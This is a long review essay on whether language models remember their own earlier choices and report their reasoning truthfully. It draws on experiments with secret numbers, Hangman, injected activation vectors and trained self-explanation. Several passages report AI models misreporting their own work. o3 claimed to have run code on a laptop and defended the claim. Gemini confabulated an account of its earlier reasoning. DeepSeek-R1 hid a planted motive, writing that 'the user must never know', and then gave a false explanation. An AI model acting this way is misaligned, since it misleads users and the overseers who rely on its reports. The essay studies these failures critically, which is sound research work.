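A model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so its state depends only on the text it has processed so far. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how this state gives a probability to each possible next token, and the software then picks one, often at random according to those probabilities. If two conversations have the same text so far, only this pick can differ.

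If a thousand users type the same request and all get "done", their conversations contain exactly the same words, so the model is in the same state in all of them. If it later tells one user 7 and another 3, that difference can't have existed when it wrote "done". It arose when the software picked a token for the final answer. Activations left over from the first turn don't change this, because the model computed them from the same text.

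The model can still have a standing preference, and may lean towards 7 whenever anyone asks, just as a man may tend to say "blue" when asked to name a colour. He has that tendency before the question, but he hasn't yet picked blue for this game.

Shkolnikov tested this on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Shkolnikov gave each model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and respond only with "DONE". The software supplied the "DONE" itself, then measured the probability the model assigned to each option when asked which one it had chosen.

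| What the conversation contained | The model's later answer |
|---|---|
| Only the instruction to choose secretly | Spread over the ten options |
| A line stating that its secret choice was option 8 | Option 8, with about 99.9% of the probability |
| A choice the software had drawn from the model's own probabilities | The same choice in about 99% of cases |

So these models can keep track of a secret if the text contains one. The first row also indicates that the identical states did not all contain the same choice. If they had all contained option 4, for example, the later answers would have concentrated on option 4.

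Shkolnikov also asked the models to explain their choice in one sentence. When the conversation included a statement that the model had chosen option 8 because it was even, the model repeated that reason. When the choice had come from a random draw, the model gave a reason for whichever option was drawn. That reason might describe something that made the option more likely, but because the model can justify any result, its explanation doesn't show that the reason affected the choice. Nisbett and Wilson made a similar criticism of people's explanations.

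The experiment also casts doubt on earlier work by Luo and colleagues, who asked models about a secret at several points in a guessing game and interpreted the changing answers as a belief that drifted over time. Shkolnikov found similar changes when no choice appeared in the conversation and almost none when one did. A person who names a different earliest memory two years later may be picking from several real memories, but these models had no earlier choice to draw on and produced a new answer to each question.

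### Ten answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tested for a secret number without asking the model to reveal it. They told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations they then asked whether the number was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 trials for each number.

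An honest player who has a number in mind says "yes" to that number and "no" to the other nine. The player may pick different numbers in different games, but the probability of "yes" to 7 is then just the probability of having picked 7. Since the player always picks exactly one number,

P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1.

For 11 of the 17 models, the sum was below 0.05 because they said "no" to almost every guess. Any single "no" is sensible, since a guess among ten numbers is usually wrong, but a player with a number in mind can't truthfully say "no" to all ten.

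A few models had sums close to 1, including Llama-3.1-8B (0.98) and one version of GPT-4o (1.09). This doesn't show that they had picked a number, because a model could reach the same total by saying "yes" at suitable rates without choosing anything. When Huang and colleagues tried GPT-4o with other ranges, its sum was 2.18 for numbers up to 3 and 0.08 for numbers up to 20. A real choice would give 1 every time, so its result for ten numbers looks like a coincidence. With ten numbers, it said "yes" to 7 in about 60% of trials and never to 1 or 2, so it did have a strong standing preference.

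Reasoning models did no better as a group, but this is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps. The trials seem to have used the same prewritten reply, in which the model says it has thought of a number, so a reasoning model would have had no chance to write a number in its trace before the question came.

Huang and colleagues also had models play a version of Twenty Questions in which they answered up to 250 questions comparing a secret object with other things. A model might say that its object was heavier than an elephant and later lighter than a cat. GPT-4o contradicted itself after an average of 75 questions and got through all 250 without a contradiction in 13.5% of games.

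They attribute these contradictions mainly to the lack of a fixed object, but their control experiment makes this doubtful. When they told GPT-4o at every step what its object was, it still contradicted itself after an average of 68 questions, though it finished 21% of games. When they also gave it the correct rankings of all the objects, it lasted 88 questions on average and finished 27.5% of games. Most of the failures must have had another cause, such as mistakes in the comparisons, so the number game is better evidence.

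### Hangman without a word

In Hangman, one player thinks of a secret word and the other guesses its letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can't host this game properly if it can read only the public conversation.

Suppose a model is hosting a game of hangman and the board shows a six-letter word ending in "ET". The word could be "planet" or "basket". If the player guesses K, the model must say "no" for "planet" and "yes" for "basket". But the conversation so far is the same for both words, so the model is equally likely to say "yes" whichever word it is supposed to have in mind. It can't be certain to answer correctly in both cases unless it has already written the word where the player can see it.

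This argument has a gap because it assumes that the same conversation could have led to either word. A model that always gave "planet" as its word would meet Baldelli and colleagues' definition of consistency without any hidden memory, since its weights would produce that word every time. When asked to reveal the word in their tests, GPT-OSS-120B most often said "planet", and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B most often said "python", perhaps because it was trained on so much computer code.

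Those preferences weren't strong enough to keep the games consistent. After four turns, one for the rules and three for guesses, Baldelli and colleagues made several copies of each conversation. In one copy, they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, they asked whether its word was a particular one of five that fit the board, including the word revealed in the first copy. A game counted as consistent only if the model said "yes" to the revealed word and "no" to the other four. Each model played 50 games under each condition.

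| What the model could read | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public conversation | 2% | 12% | 4% | 12% |
| The conversation and all its earlier reasoning | 94% | 82% | 94% | 98% |
| The conversation and a short private note | 76% | 98% | 92% | 100% |

These are all reasoning models, so they could have chosen a word in their reasoning traces. In the first condition, the software deleted those traces after each turn. In the last condition, a separate step rewrote a private note after each turn that listed things such as the secret word and the letters guessed. The notes were usually under 100 tokens, about a tenth the length of the full reasoning.

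Four existing memory systems for chatbots didn't help, scoring between 0% and 14%. They mostly save and search the conversation, which never included the secret word. One system, for example, recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H.

With no word to check the candidates against, the models failed in different ways. GPT-OSS-120B often answered "yes" to several candidates. GPT-OSS-20B tended to answer "no" to every candidate, including the word it had revealed in another copy of the same conversation.

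Baldelli and colleagues ran the same test on a more practical task, in which a medical student questions a model that is supposed to have a secret illness. When the models could see only the public conversation, they were consistent in 2% to 26% of sessions. A student could therefore spend a session narrowing down a diagnosis when the answers weren't based on any particular illness. A private note raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 26% to 96%, but Qwen3-32B reached only 18%. Qwen3-32B often revealed the illness, which also counted as a failure, so memory alone doesn't explain its low score.

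### GALAXY becomes JUNGLE

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues also played Hangman with three widely used assistants: ChatGPT (running GPT-5.1), Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three said they had thought of a word, drew the blanks and answered when the user asked whether the word contained an A.

Gemini displays summaries of its reasoning, so readers can follow its game more closely. In the first turn it chose GALAXY and drew six blanks. By the second turn it could no longer read that choice. Its summary gave the secret word as JUNGLE, and it told the user there was no A. ChatGPT wrote no reasoning trace, so it probably never had a word.

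Both assistants replied "no A", and nothing in the replies distinguished a lost choice from one that was never made. Gemini's first choice did affect the conversation, since JUNGLE has six letters, like GALAXY. The blanks limited what Gemini could say next, but Gemini couldn't tell from them which word it had chosen.

The user then asked each assistant to be completely honest about whether the word was written anywhere in the conversation. All three admitted that it wasn't and that they had no word. This is better than insisting on an invented one, but the user had strongly suggested this answer by asking them to admit that they didn't "have" the word if they couldn't see it.

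Gemini also said it had checked the guess against every word that fit the board, not one specific word. This doesn't match the reasoning summary from the previous turn, which named JUNGLE. Gemini was right that it had no stored word, but it seems to have confabulated its description of its earlier reasoning. Anyone who knew how chatbots work but hadn't seen the summary might have given the same explanation. This is only one conversation, though, and a summary may leave out part of the reasoning.

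### Which systems remove earlier reasoning?

Each time a user sends a message, the software assembles the text the model will read. This text includes the earlier messages and replies but may leave out the reasoning traces that came before those replies. Traces are often far longer than the answers, so removing them saves space in the context.

It used to be normal for a model to lose its earlier reasoning. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, from the period of GPT-5.5, explained that the software carried over the messages and answers from each step but discarded the reasoning. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* similarly said that Claude does not see its earlier reasoning in later turns.

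Both companies have since changed the rule for many of their newer models. The current documentation from OpenAI and Anthropic's *Thinking* guide give these defaults for developers who build software on the models:

| Model | Reasoning from earlier turns |
|---|---|
| OpenAI models released before GPT-5.6 | Removed |
| GPT-5.6 models | Kept |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and all Fable and Mythos models | Kept |
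| Older Claude Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku up to 4.5 | Removed |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the assistants in the Hangman demonstration, are on the older side of this divide. A newer model might do better at the same game, but only if it writes the word in its trace. Claude can skip reasoning when a request seems simple, as a request to play Hangman easily could.

Even newer models can lose their earlier reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* lists several ways this happens. Claude Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, so if a developer's software switches from Fable to Opus mid-conversation, Opus continues without it. The same thing happens when one model refuses a request and a fallback model takes over. For some models, moving to an unconnected account also removes the reasoning, and developers may delete it themselves. OpenAI's models can reuse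 reasoning only within the same model family.

These switches usually cause no error message. A user who asks "Why did you suggest that?" may be talking to a different model from the one that made the suggestion. The new model can read the suggestion but not the reasoning behind it, and it may explain the suggestion as though it had made it instead of saying that the reasoning is missing.

### The laptop that o3 did not have

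The best-known fabrications of this kind came from OpenAI's o3. The nonprofit research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version and published the results in April 2025. That version had no tool for running code, but it often claimed to have run some and defended the claim when users questioned it.

A user asked o3 for a large random prime number. o3 supplied a number and said it had used a program to generate and test it, but it had not run any program. When the user pointed out that the number wasn't prime, o3 blamed a copying mistake, and it later said the real prime was lost because it had closed the program. Like Bortolotti's patient Henry, who said his children were adopted, o3 defended a false story by adding to it.

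Transluce collected more than a thousand conversations, some with human testers and others with AI agents that looked for odd behaviour. In 71 of them, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer. The count doesn't show how often ordinary users would have seen this claim, because the testers were pressing o3 about its actions.

Transluce suggested several explanations, including the removal of reasoning traces and training that rewards a correct final answer however the model reaches it. With the traces removed, o3 could see a number it had given but not the reasoning that produced it. When a user asked how it had found the number, it still had to answer, and "I ran a script on my laptop" is what a human programmer might truthfully say. The claim had no obvious benefit for o3, which makes confabulation more plausible than a planned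 lie.

Missing traces can explain why o3 couldn't give a correct account, but not why it gave a false one instead of saying that it didn't know. They also can't explain a false claim in the same reply as the original answer, because the trace was still available then. Transluce also found false claims about running code in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, though less often than in OpenAI's reasoning models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write no separate traces, so there were none to remove. Removing traces probably made the problem worse without being its only cause.

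The assistants in the Hangman demonstration were newer than o3 and gave up their pretence after one direct question. That may be a real improvement, but the two cases aren't closely comparable. The assistants only had to admit that they had no word in a game, and the question told them what to admit. In contrast, o3's users challenged a specific piece of work that it had presented as finished.

OpenAI now lets developers choose whether a GPT-5.6 model reads its reasoning from earlier turns, which would allow a much better test. Researchers could ask the model for a large prime without giving it any tools, then copy the conversation and remove the reasoning from one copy. In both copies, they would ask how it had found the number. If false claims about running code were much more common without the reasoning, that would support Transluce's hypothesis. If they were equally common, something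 else would be causing them, perhaps a trained habit of always having an explanation.

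## Do models report earlier reasoning that is still available to them?

A model can misdescribe its own work even when the whole conversation is still available to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers asked how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

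The researchers had traced the activations that led to the answer and found two parallel routes. One estimated the total at around 92. The other dealt only with the last digits, using the memorized fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together the routes give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, without either one carrying a 1.

The activations from the sum were still available to the model, but it gave an explanation that anyone who had been to school would have guessed. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do sums without such a guide. The school method would also be the wrong explanation for some other models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on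 a spiral and add them in a way that resembles turning the hand of a clock.

The model may have taken the question as a request to show its working, just as a mother who knows at once that the answer is 95 may still write out the carrying for her son. But "I added the ones" is a statement about what happened, and a user cannot tell if it is only a demonstration. Anthropic also warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it could have missed a carrying step, although the two routes it found are enough to produce the answer.

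The steps a model writes before its answer can also misdescribe how it reached that answer. When Claude computed the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step it described, the square root of 64. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that researchers found no sign of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards from the hint. A model that rereads its reasoning trace may therefore be relying on an inaccurate record.

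### A reason the researchers wrote themselves

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote part of the reasoning trace themselves to be sure of what it contained. They gave three open reasoning models 50 requests such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century". The models almost always included one particular item in their answers to each request, in this example Albert Einstein.

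They then inserted an instruction into the trace to leave that item out, along with a reason, and let the model continue as if it had written the instruction itself. Some of the reasons were plausible, such as that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme, such as that Einstein was a human and the model hated humans. Each model answered each request 100 times with each kind of reason.

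Afterwards the researchers asked the model why the item was missing. A second model judged whether the reply gave the inserted reason as the first model's own. On a sample of 500 replies, the second model agreed with the majority of human judges 93.6% of the time.

| Model | Still listed the item (extreme reason) | Still listed the item (plausible reason) | Admitted the extreme reason | Admitted the plausible reason |
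|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

Without an inserted reason, all three models listed the expected item more than 99% of the time, so the passage changed their answers. Yet they usually gave a different explanation for omitting the item, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields.

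Some of these admission rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say in one place that they asked the question only when the item was missing, and in another that they asked it after all 30,000 answers. If they always asked, DeepSeek-R1 often had no omission to explain. With plausible reasons, it left the item out of only 56.4% of its answers, so its admission rate among those answers could be as high as 35.3/56.4 ≈ 63%. With extreme reasons, the same correction raises its rate only from 5% to 7%.

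### Forgetting or withholding?

Hao and colleagues published two of the conversations with DeepSeek-R1 in full. In one, the model retrieved the reason for its earlier decision but did not report it to the user. Its second trace mentions "my earlier decision to exclude Einstein" and attributes it to resentment of humanity. It continues, "But I can't reveal that irrational bias", and later adds that "the user must never know". The model then told the user that the list favoured scientists whose main achievements came later in the century.

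The other conversation is harder to interpret. In the second trace, the model calls the list "intentionally provocative" and never mentions hatred. Its first answer had already named Einstein among its notable omissions, so the model could have confabulated this account from the visible list alone, even though the real reason was still in its context.

In both conversations, the system prompt told the model that its reasoning was private and that users could not see it without permission. This instruction makes concealment more likely, but it doesn't excuse a false explanation, since the model could have declined to give its reasons. Hao and colleagues don't state whether they used the instruction in every run. They may have used it more widely, because one admission they quote from the main experiment also refers to a private section that the user can't see.

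Withholding would also explain why all three models admitted the plausible reasons far more often than the extreme ones, since both kinds were equally easy to read in the trace. However, a model could sometimes guess a plausible reason without reading the trace. Someone explaining why Coca-Cola is missing from a list of famous drinks companies might mention sugar, which was the inserted reason, but nobody would guess hatred of humans. Researchers could measure the guessing by asking the same question with the trace deleted.

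The extreme reasons may also have encouraged the model to play a character. A trace containing "I hate humans" reads like the thoughts of a villain, who would have reason to hide them. In the first conversation, DeepSeek-R1 wrote "I feel satisfied with this rebellion". The user still got a false explanation, but the rates for extreme reasons may be a poor guide to how models explain ordinary answers.

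DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the influence of the same kind of text more openly when it came from the user. In a case study about American presidents, the researchers put the hateful passage about Abraham Lincoln in the user's message, and the model said it had left Lincoln out because the user told it to. When they moved the passage to the system prompt, the model instead gave a reason a historian might give.

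Hao and colleagues also looked for signs of deception in Qwen3-8B's activations. During its explanations, the activations correlated at up to 0.56 with a pattern linked to flattering the user and 0.41 with one linked to dishonesty. These are the highest values across the 50 items, and the researchers give no comparable figures for honest explanations, so the correlations are weak evidence that the model was deliberately concealing anything.

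### Planting a concept in the activations

A model that quotes its trace is reading text that an outsider with access could read just as well. To test whether models can report anything that isn't written down, Lindsey changed their activations directly, a method called concept injection.

The first step is to make a steering vector for a concept such as bread. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. Adding the result to the activations at one layer in a different conversation gives

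*h*(new) = *h* + *αv*,

where *h* stands for the original activations, *v* for the bread vector and *α* for the strength of the injection.

In that conversation, a researcher told Claude that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. The text was the same whether or not there was an injection, so only the activations could make the answers differ. To succeed, Claude had to say it detected something before mentioning the concept, then name the concept correctly. The required order ruled out the possibility that Claude had inferred the injection from seeing the concept in its own answer.

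Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" to unrelated questions that it would normally answer "no".

In one failed trial with the ocean vector, the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had affected its words, but the model did not report it. Stronger injections could overwhelm the model. With the dust vector, for example, it claimed that there was a speck of dust.

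Even a successful answer may be partly invented. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Claude correctly linked it to loudness or shouting, but also called it "overly intense". Lindsey could verify that Claude had detected the vector and identified the concept, but not that it was "overly intense".

### Did you mean to say "bread"?

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to testing memory of a past choice. Claude reads a sentence and has to say the first word that comes to mind. Lindsey fills in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asks whether Claude meant to say it. Claude normally answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

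Claude could work out that "bread" wasn't its own word by rereading the conversation, since the word has nothing to do with the sentence. To test whether Claude also uses its earlier activations, Lindsey added the vector for "bread" while Claude was processing the sentence, before the reply. The text stayed the same, but Claude accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

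A vector for another word did not have this effect, nor did the bread vector when Lindsey added it to the later question. Claude's answer therefore depended on what its activations contained before the reply. Claude could also still copy the sentence correctly, so the injection had not simply replaced what it read.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can consult its own earlier state, although here doing so led to a false conclusion. It isn't clear what kind of state Claude consulted. It may have been something like an intention to say "bread", or the injection may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that "bread" looked like a natural reply. Lindsey accepts that a model could use anything between these two.

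People who come to remember getting lost in a mall make a similar mistake, and they add details too. But they had heard a story, whereas Lindsey planted the concept directly and told Claude nothing about it. Researchers can plant a childhood memory many years after the supposed event, but the bread vector worked only when Lindsey added it before the reply. In this respect, Claude was less easily misled than people who mistake something they imagined last week for a childhood memory.

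### Something is there, and it must be an apple

Detecting an injection and knowing what it contains may be separate abilities. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated Lindsey's first experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B detected between 4% and 54% of the injections but named only 1% to 14% of the concepts. Llama 3.1 405B detected 4% to 32% and named 1% to 13%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one.

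When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time (3,542 of 4,733 cases). "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3%. Qwen's wrong guesses other than "apple" still tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts the researchers had injected. Lindsey found a similar pattern in a version of Claude Opus 4 trained to avoid refusals, which sometimes claimed to detect a thought when there was none, most often "apple" or "elephant".

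If the models had a vague sense of the content, we would expect near misses, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models notice that something is unusual and then guess what it is. On this view, when a model answers correctly, it is usually because the injection itself made it more likely to say the word.

A general tendency to say "apple" explains only some of the "apple" guesses. When simply asked for a word, Qwen gave "apple" a probability of 97%, but Llama gave it 0.01%. We also can't tell from the wrong guesses where the right ones came from, because a model that could sometimes read the content and otherwise fell back on "apple" would make the same errors.

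Other experiments examined correct identifications more directly. In one, Qwen appeared to have said the injected word earlier in the conversation, in place of its usual "Ok". This raised its rate of correct identification from 6% to 24% at one layer, while its detection rate rose by at most about 11 percentage points at any layer. In another, the researchers stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer. Its detection rate hardly changed, but with injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.

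With injections at the earlier layers, however, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Some information about the concept must therefore have lasted until Qwen answered, though this doesn't prove that Qwen recognized it as an injected thought.

Lederman and Mahowald also found that some detections may be false. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where this was less of a problem, injections led it to say in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, and to agree in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often there than it made any of these other claims, so the researchers still think it detects something.

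In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) present evidence that some of the content does reach the model's answers. They injected one of nine concepts into a Qwen model's earlier context and measured how much information its answers gave about which concept it was. If each concept is equally likely, a perfect answer gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits. The model's answers gave 0.61 bits. After the model read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, they gave 1.05 bits, about a third of the maximum.

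The document also raised the model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method can't clearly separate recognizing a concept from becoming more likely to say it. The rise in detection is harder to dismiss because it suggests the model had a usable signal that it normally didn't report.

### Injected, or merely odd?

The models might also be detecting that something is unusual, rather than that someone altered their activations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* points out that the two are always true together in Lindsey's trials, so a model that could detect only the first would get the same score.

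To separate them, the researchers added a condition in which they left the activations unchanged and told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as an injected thought. When the researchers also offered "manipulation through the text" as a possible answer, Llama did little better than chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

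This criticism matters a great deal for memory, because these open models could register that something was unusual without being able to say whether it came from the text or from inside them. Claude Opus 4.5 had the same problem when it mistook the source of its character document. The criticism matters less for Lindsey's own definition, which allows a model to recognize only that a thought is unusual. The researchers couldn't test the version of Claude that Lindsey used, and they think training could probably teach a model to tell the two sources apart.

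They raise a different objection to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, which is that a task can be about a model's activations without requiring the model to consult them. Llama was given sentences with labels that the researchers had calculated from its activations, and it learned to predict the labels of new sentences. But a simple classifier with access only to the words did at least as well. When the labels were unrelated to the sentences' meaning, Llama was barely more accurate than if it had always chosen the most common label.

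### What stops a model from saying yes?

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, produces its answer. One set of features promotes "no" by default. Features in earlier layers respond to many kinds of injection and can suppress that default. Naming the concept relies on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's findings.

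The study also tested whether some injections simply push the model towards "yes". Suppose an injection *v* works only if its push in the "yes" direction *d* is greater than some threshold *c*:

*v* · *d* > *c*.

Since the model says "no" when there is no injection, *c* can't be negative. The opposite injection, −*v*, pushes equally hard the other way, so it should never produce a "yes". But when the researchers subtracted one vector from the other in pairs of concepts that Gemma detected easily, both the result and its opposite produced detections in 23% of pairs, which a single push towards "yes" can't explain.

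We would also expect a general detector of oddness to look roughly like a network that responds to many kinds of disturbance. The findings therefore don't answer the objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, but they show that the reports depend on organized processing inside the model.

The ability to detect injections appears during post-training. Before post-training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In an OLMo model, supervised fine-tuning did not help, but training on preferred and rejected answers did. The subject of those examples hardly mattered, so nobody seems to have taught the model to detect injections specifically.

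Post-training can also suppress the reports. Removing a pattern linked to refusals from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate from 0% to 7.3%. If half of all trials contained an injection, 63.8/(63.8 + 7.3) ≈ 90% of the altered model's "yes" answers would be correct. The original model could apparently detect many of the injections it failed to report.

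### Which of the nine sentences?

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, avoided the bias towards "yes" or "no" by asking where an injection was. OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences while the researchers added a vector to its activations for one of them, and it then had to say which one. For comparison, the researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to identify that sentence from the model's activations just before it answered.

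| Stage of pretraining | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Chance is one in nine, or 11.1%. So early in pretraining, the answer was very easy to read from the activations, but the model couldn't report it. The comparison favours the probe because it learned from 288 labelled examples and the model saw none.

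By the end the model answered well, but Rubin and colleagues argue that this is less impressive than it sounds. The injected vector was four times as large as a typical activation, and it left a trace that spread through the network without any learning. Even in an untrained model with random weights, a probe found the right sentence 37% of the time. Reporting such an obvious disturbance is much easier than explaining how one reached an answer. The model's accuracy also depended heavily on the set-up, falling to 37.7% when the injection came six layers later.

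The base model's score doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that models need post-training to detect injections, because the tasks are different. To report whether there was an injection at all, a model needs a threshold for how much disturbance counts as a "yes". It doesn't need one to choose among nine sentences, because it only has to pick the one that stands out most.

### Training models to explain their own computations

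If activations contain information that models don't report, training might teach them to report it. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used existing research methods to work out correct explanations of a small Llama model, then fine-tuned models to produce those explanations.

The researchers asked for three kinds of explanation. The first describes what a feature responds to, such as "city names" for a feature that is active for "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". The second predicts the effect of replacing some activations, for example with those from a sentence about Rome instead of Paris. The third predicts how removing part of the question, such as a hint that the answer is B, would change the answer. A model that could reliably make this third kind of prediction could tell a user whether the hint had affected its answer.

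Li and colleagues trained several models to describe Llama-3.1-8B's features, to test whether a model can explain itself better than other models can. The table shows how well their descriptions matched the reference descriptions for features outside the training data. It also gives scores for a harder task, describing the model's full activations, where 100 would mean the descriptions perfectly predicted the pattern of activity.

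| Source of the descriptions | Individual features | Full activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, an earlier version | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger relative | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, from another company | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Description of the most similar feature in the training data | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

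Training clearly helped Llama describe its own features, and it described its full activations much better than the larger model did. Li and colleagues also report an advantage for self-explanation in the other two tasks. But the earlier version of Llama did just as well as Llama itself in the table. As in Song and colleagues' experiments on grammar, most of a model's apparent advantage in describing itself disappears when it is compared with a nearly identical model.

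Some of the remaining advantage may come from format. Llama can use its own activations directly, but a model of a different size needs an extra component to translate them. When Li and colleagues trained that component only during the main training, the larger Llama scored 12.6 on full activations. When they prepared it beforehand, the score rose to 33.8. A better translation might close more of the gap.

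As in Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, the explanations describe the model as it was before fine-tuning. For the first two kinds of explanation, the researchers also give the model the activations to interpret, whereas a model asked how it reached an answer a minute ago has to find the relevant activations itself.

A similar method might teach a model to say that it had estimated 36 + 59 and worked out the last digit separately, but the training would require correct accounts of many such calculations. Li and colleagues could produce tens of thousands of explanations automatically because each covered a single feature or a single change. By contrast, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours in 2025 to understand how Claude had processed one prompt of a few dozen words.
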